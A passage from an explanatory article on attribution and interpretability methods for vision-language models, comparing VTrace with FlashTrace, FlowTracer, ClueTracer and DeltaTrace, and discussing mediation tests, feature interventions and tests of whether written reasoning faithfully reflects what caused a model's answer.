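Hiding the image first causes a drop of 2, and hiding it after the text causes a further drop of only 1, so the image's average is 1.5. Its share is 1.5/6, or 25%. If the image scores originally add up to 1 and the text scores to 9, VTrace multiplies every image score by 3, so the totals become 3 and 9 and the image has 25% of the combined score. The image patches keep the same ranking.

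This step applies only if both shares are positive, which could be a problem for tracing hallucinations. In the example of the spatula that a model called a knife, the photo made "knife" less likely. Hiding the photo would therefore make the false answer more likely, and the image's share could be negative. In that case, VTrace would leave the original scores unchanged, even though someone investigating the error would want to know how the model overrode the picture. The direct weights can't be negative, so a patch that counted against the error can't receive a negative score.

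### How well the rankings predict the response

Yuan and colleagues compared VTrace with seven other methods on six sets of visual questions, mainly using Qwen3-VL-8B. In the deletion test, they hid the highest-ranked tokens first, in up to 20 steps, and measured how quickly the original response became less likely. They hid tokens by blurring image regions and replacing the question's words with padding. In the insertion test, they started with everything hidden and restored the tokens in the same order. The score for each test is the area under its curve, normalized to run from 0 to 1. A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

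With image and text ranked together, VTrace's average insertion score was 0.614, which is 7.1% higher than the 0.573 for the best of the seven methods on each question set. Its deletion score was 0.182 compared with 0.222, or 18.0% lower. When only image patches counted, the insertion score improved by 6.8% and the deletion score by 9.3%.

The team also removed one part of VTrace at a time:

| Version | Image insertion | Image deletion | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
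|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTrace | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting averages | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without rescaling | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Most of the benefit comes from the indirect paths. The other two parts help only a little, although the low ranking of images relative to text was one of the two problems VTrace was meant to solve.

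Some of the influence seems to travel along long paths. The image received 0.7% of the credit for the answer when only direct weights were counted, 1.6% with paths of up to two links, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths. Including longer paths also made the rankings better at predicting the effects of hiding tokens, which suggests that the extra credit isn't just an artifact of counting more paths.

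VTrace also beat the other methods on responses with wrong answers, which matter for tracing errors, but its lead was smaller. Its deletion score for images was about 12% lower than the best alternative's when the answer was right and 6% lower when it was wrong. On another model, InternVL3.5-8B, it narrowly lost two of the 12 main comparisons. Yuan and colleagues warn that VTrace can miss an important part of the image if the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect it. They tested it mainly on questions about images, so the results may not hold for sound or video.

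### Other ways to trace the reasoning

VTrace's closest competitor was FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues developed for text. FlashTrace first scores the tokens that influenced the answer. It then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights for a new target and traces that target in turn:

final input score = input score in first pass + (share of credit on reasoning) × input score in second pass

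For example, the first pass might assign 10% of the credit to the input and 90% to the reasoning. If the second pass traces 40% of the reasoning's credit to the input, the input's total is 0.10 + 0.90 · 0.40 = 0.46, or 46%. The remaining 54% stays with earlier reasoning. More passes could trace it further, but Pan and colleagues used only one repeat in their experiments.

Even one repeat can help a lot. On a task where a model has to follow a value through a series of variable assignments, FlashTrace ranked 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens in its top tenth, compared with at most 25% for the five older methods. It also handles a long span in a single pass, so tracing 5,000 tokens took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative. A version that traced every reasoning token separately had a slightly better deletion score (0.116 compared with 0.128, where lower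 is better), so the shortcut loses a little accuracy.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, take a different approach with FlowTracer. Attention weights show many connections that lead nowhere, such as an idea that the model considers and then abandons. FlowTracer first calculates how much influence from each token can reach the answer, then changes the weights to match:

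h(i) = Σ_k W_ik · h(k), with h = 1 at the answer

W′_ik = W_ik · h(k) / h(i)

Suppose a word passes a weight of 0.4 to a useful step with h = 0.5 and another 0.4 to an abandoned idea with h = 0. Then h(i) = 0.20, and the new weights are 0.4 · 0.5 / 0.20 = 1 for the useful step and 0 for the abandoned idea. The new weights out of each token always add up to 1, so influence neither grows nor fades along a path. VTrace has no such rule, and its totals can exceed 1.

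FlowTracer starts by giving every word of the question equal influence, so it is better suited to finding important words in the middle of the reasoning than to ranking inputs. Dong and colleagues use it to reward those words during training.

ClueTracer, from Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClueTracer*, connects a question to image patches through the words of the response:

score(patch) = Σ_t (attention from word t to key question words) × (attention from word t to patch)

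A patch scores well if the words in the response attend both to it and to the important parts of the question. ClueTracer crops the highest-scoring regions and gives them to the model, along with the original image, for a second attempt. On HallusionBench, a test of visual hallucinations, this raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by 4.6 to 14.6 percentage points.

The aim is to correct the answer, and a corrected answer doesn't show what caused the original error. The model may have ignored the region at first and used it only after seeing the enlarged crop. The score also links a patch and a question word because the same word attends to both, so it doesn't follow influence from one step of the reasoning to the next.

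All these methods discard or ignore opposing influence. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps it, though so far only for text. It runs the model on the original input and again with the chosen tokens masked, keeping the response fixed. It then works backward through each operation in the model to divide the measured change in log-probability among the tokens. Tokens that support the response get positive scores, and those that oppose it get negative scores.

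When two quantities in a product both change, DeltaTrace splits the product's change between them by multiplying each one's change by the other's average. For example, if an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 0.2 to 1.8. The weight's share is 0.4 · 2 = 0.8 and the value's share is 2 · 0.4 = 0.8, which together account for the full increase of 1.6.

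The final scores also add up to the measured change, so a user can sum them over a sentence or a page. Individual scores may still be wrong, because they depend on the rules that Liang and colleagues chose for dividing the total. But on ten of 13 tasks, hiding the tokens that DeltaTrace ranked highest worked better than hiding those ranked highest by any of six other methods. FlashTrace did better on the other three, where the model had to find the values of several keys. Negative scores could also help find counter-evidence that a model received but overrode, which methods with only positive scores can't identify.

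### Testing the middle of a path

VTrace tests influence by hiding parts of the input while leaving the written reasoning in place. If blurring the officer's cap makes the words "wearing" and "badge" less likely, the cap probably influenced those words. But the answer might have depended on something else, and the model might have mentioned the badge only as description. Hiding inputs, as OmniTrace's ablation tests also do, checks the influence of the input but not of the intermediate reasoning.

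A mediation test checks the middle by changing an intermediate step and holding everything else fixed. If the answer changes to match, the step was part of the cause. Suppose the model writes "He is wearing a police badge" and answers that the man is a police officer. Researchers change "police" to "fire brigade" in the sentence, leave the photo alone, and let the model continue. These are made-up probabilities for the answer "police officer":

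| Photo | Original sentence | Edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Cap blurred | 0.93 | 0.05 |

Editing the sentence without changing the photo lowers the probability by 0.65, so the answer depends heavily on the sentence. Blurring the cap while keeping the original sentence lowers the probability by only 0.02, so the cap has little influence except through the sentence. That 0.02 is a natural direct effect, like the shortcuts around the fusion of text and image, but it is easier to measure because researchers can hold a sentence fixed.

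The photo makes a difference of 0.25 when the sentence is wrong and 0.02 when it is right, so the size of its direct influence depends on which sentence the researchers hold fixed. They also have to blur the cap and let the model write the sentence again to find out whether the cap produced the sentence. Without this step, they know only that the sentence affected the answer.

Dong and colleagues tested the middle of the path more broadly, using arithmetic word problems. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens, so that information could no longer pass through them, and generated the rest again:

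| Blocked tokens | Answer changed | Switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

This is good evidence that FlowTracer finds positions that matter, but blocking random tokens already changed almost 30% of the answers, so choosing the high-flow tokens added about 16 percentage points. Many of the high-flow tokens are punctuation, line breaks, variable names or operators, where models seem to collect information from the preceding text. Blocking a comma can show that important information passed through it, but not what the information was.

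### Replacing Texas with California

A more specific test changes the content of an intermediate step. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly continued with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so Texas is a bridge entity. The model wrote no reasoning, so if it used Texas, it did so internally.

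1. The researchers built a substitute for part of the model out of features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or capital cities.
2. They drew an attribution graph of how the features influenced one another. One path ran from Dallas to Texas, then combined Texas with the idea of a capital to produce Austin.
3. They suppressed the features for Dallas in the original model. Activity for Texas fell, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed.
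4. They found the features for California by using a similar prompt about Oakland. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones.

The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. The prompt still said Dallas, so the change to the middle step must have caused the new answer. A strong enough change to a model's internals can force many different outputs, but this answer is hard to explain that way because the researchers inserted California, not Sacramento, and the model still had to find the capital.

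For the opera house, a similar test would replace the internal representation of Utzon with that of Santiago Calatrava. If the model followed the chain, its answer should change from Copenhagen to Valencia.

Some of the influence may have bypassed Texas, because Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut paths that could connect Dallas directly to Austin. Some other replacements needed a stronger intervention, particularly those that inserted a place other than a US state. The features describe the substitute model better than the real one, and the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The published cases are successes, so they show that a model can reason in steps internally, but not how often it does.

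### Editing written reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to change because researchers can edit the text. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) removes one unit of a vision model's reasoning at a time, gives the model the remaining text with the same image and question, and counts how often a correct answer becomes wrong. A reasoning trace with eight units needs eight trials.

This test can miss a necessary fact that appears twice in the reasoning, just as leave-one-out misses a helmet that is visible in two neighboring seconds. The test also starts with correct answers, but to trace a hallucination, researchers would need to start with a wrong answer and look for a change that makes it right. They would also need to rerun the unedited reasoning, because answers can change by chance.

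Deleting text can leave an obvious gap, so another option is to replace a step with a false one. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses changes meant to break the causal chain while keeping the text coherent. If the answer then changes, garbled writing should be a less likely cause.

Some models also include pictures in their reasoning, such as a crop of the region they are discussing. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that these models' answers changed significantly when researchers altered the text of the reasoning, but stayed nearly the same when they altered the pictures. The paper concludes that the models largely ignored the visual evidence.

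This is a warning for methods that cite image regions as links in a chain, because a crop may be accurate and relevant without affecting the answer. However, the result doesn't show that the models ignored the original image. They may not have needed the crop if they could still use the full image, or they may have already described the crop's content in text. Changing the crop and the related text together would help distinguish these explanations.

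The strong reaction to edited text is also ambiguous. A model might follow a false sentence because its answer depended on that step of its reasoning, or because it tends to defer to any text it receives. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) points out this problem in medical vision-language models. The paper changes the models' written reasoning in clinically meaningful ways and adds controls for deference.

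Suppose a model looks at an X-ray and correctly writes in its reasoning that the left lung is clear, and changing this to "the left lung shows fluid" reverses its diagnosis in 40% of cases. One possible control is to put the same false sentence in the user's message instead. If that reverses the diagnosis in 38% of cases, most of the effect could come from the model deferring to what it is told, rather than from the step's role in its reasoning. The test would then be better evidence of how the model reacts to new text than of how it reached its original diagnosis.

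### When the proof is not the cause

Even a method that traces every path correctly may not return the evidence that proves a claim false. If a model wrote the caption about an architect born in Oslo before a fact-checker found the pages that refute it, those pages can't have influenced the model through its prompt. The model might have learned from them during training, but showing that would require a different test.

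The difference remains even if the model receives the whole chain. Suppose its input contains the photo, a page about the Sydney Opera House, Utzon's biography and a leaflet about Oslo's own opera house. It answers that the architect was born in Oslo. Researchers remove one text at a time and measure the probability of "Oslo" again, with these made-up results:

| Input | Probability of "Oslo" |
|---|---|
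| Photo and all three texts | 0.80 |
| Without the page about the Sydney building | 0.80 |
| Without Utzon's biography | 0.84 |
| Without the leaflet | 0.10 |

The biography and the page about the building prove the answer false, but neither caused the error. In fact, the error became slightly more likely without the biography. The leaflet caused most of the error, although everything in it is true and it doesn't mention Utzon's birthplace.

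A mediation test could then show how the leaflet had this effect. If the model's reasoning includes "This opera house is in Oslo", researchers could change "Oslo" to "Sydney" and let the model continue. If it now answers "Copenhagen", confusing the two buildings was probably a step towards the error. If it still answers "Oslo", the leaflet may have influenced the answer in another way, such as by making the word "Oslo" more likely in general.

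A search for counter-evidence should find the biography, but it could reasonably rank the leaflet low, so it probably wouldn't reveal this cause.
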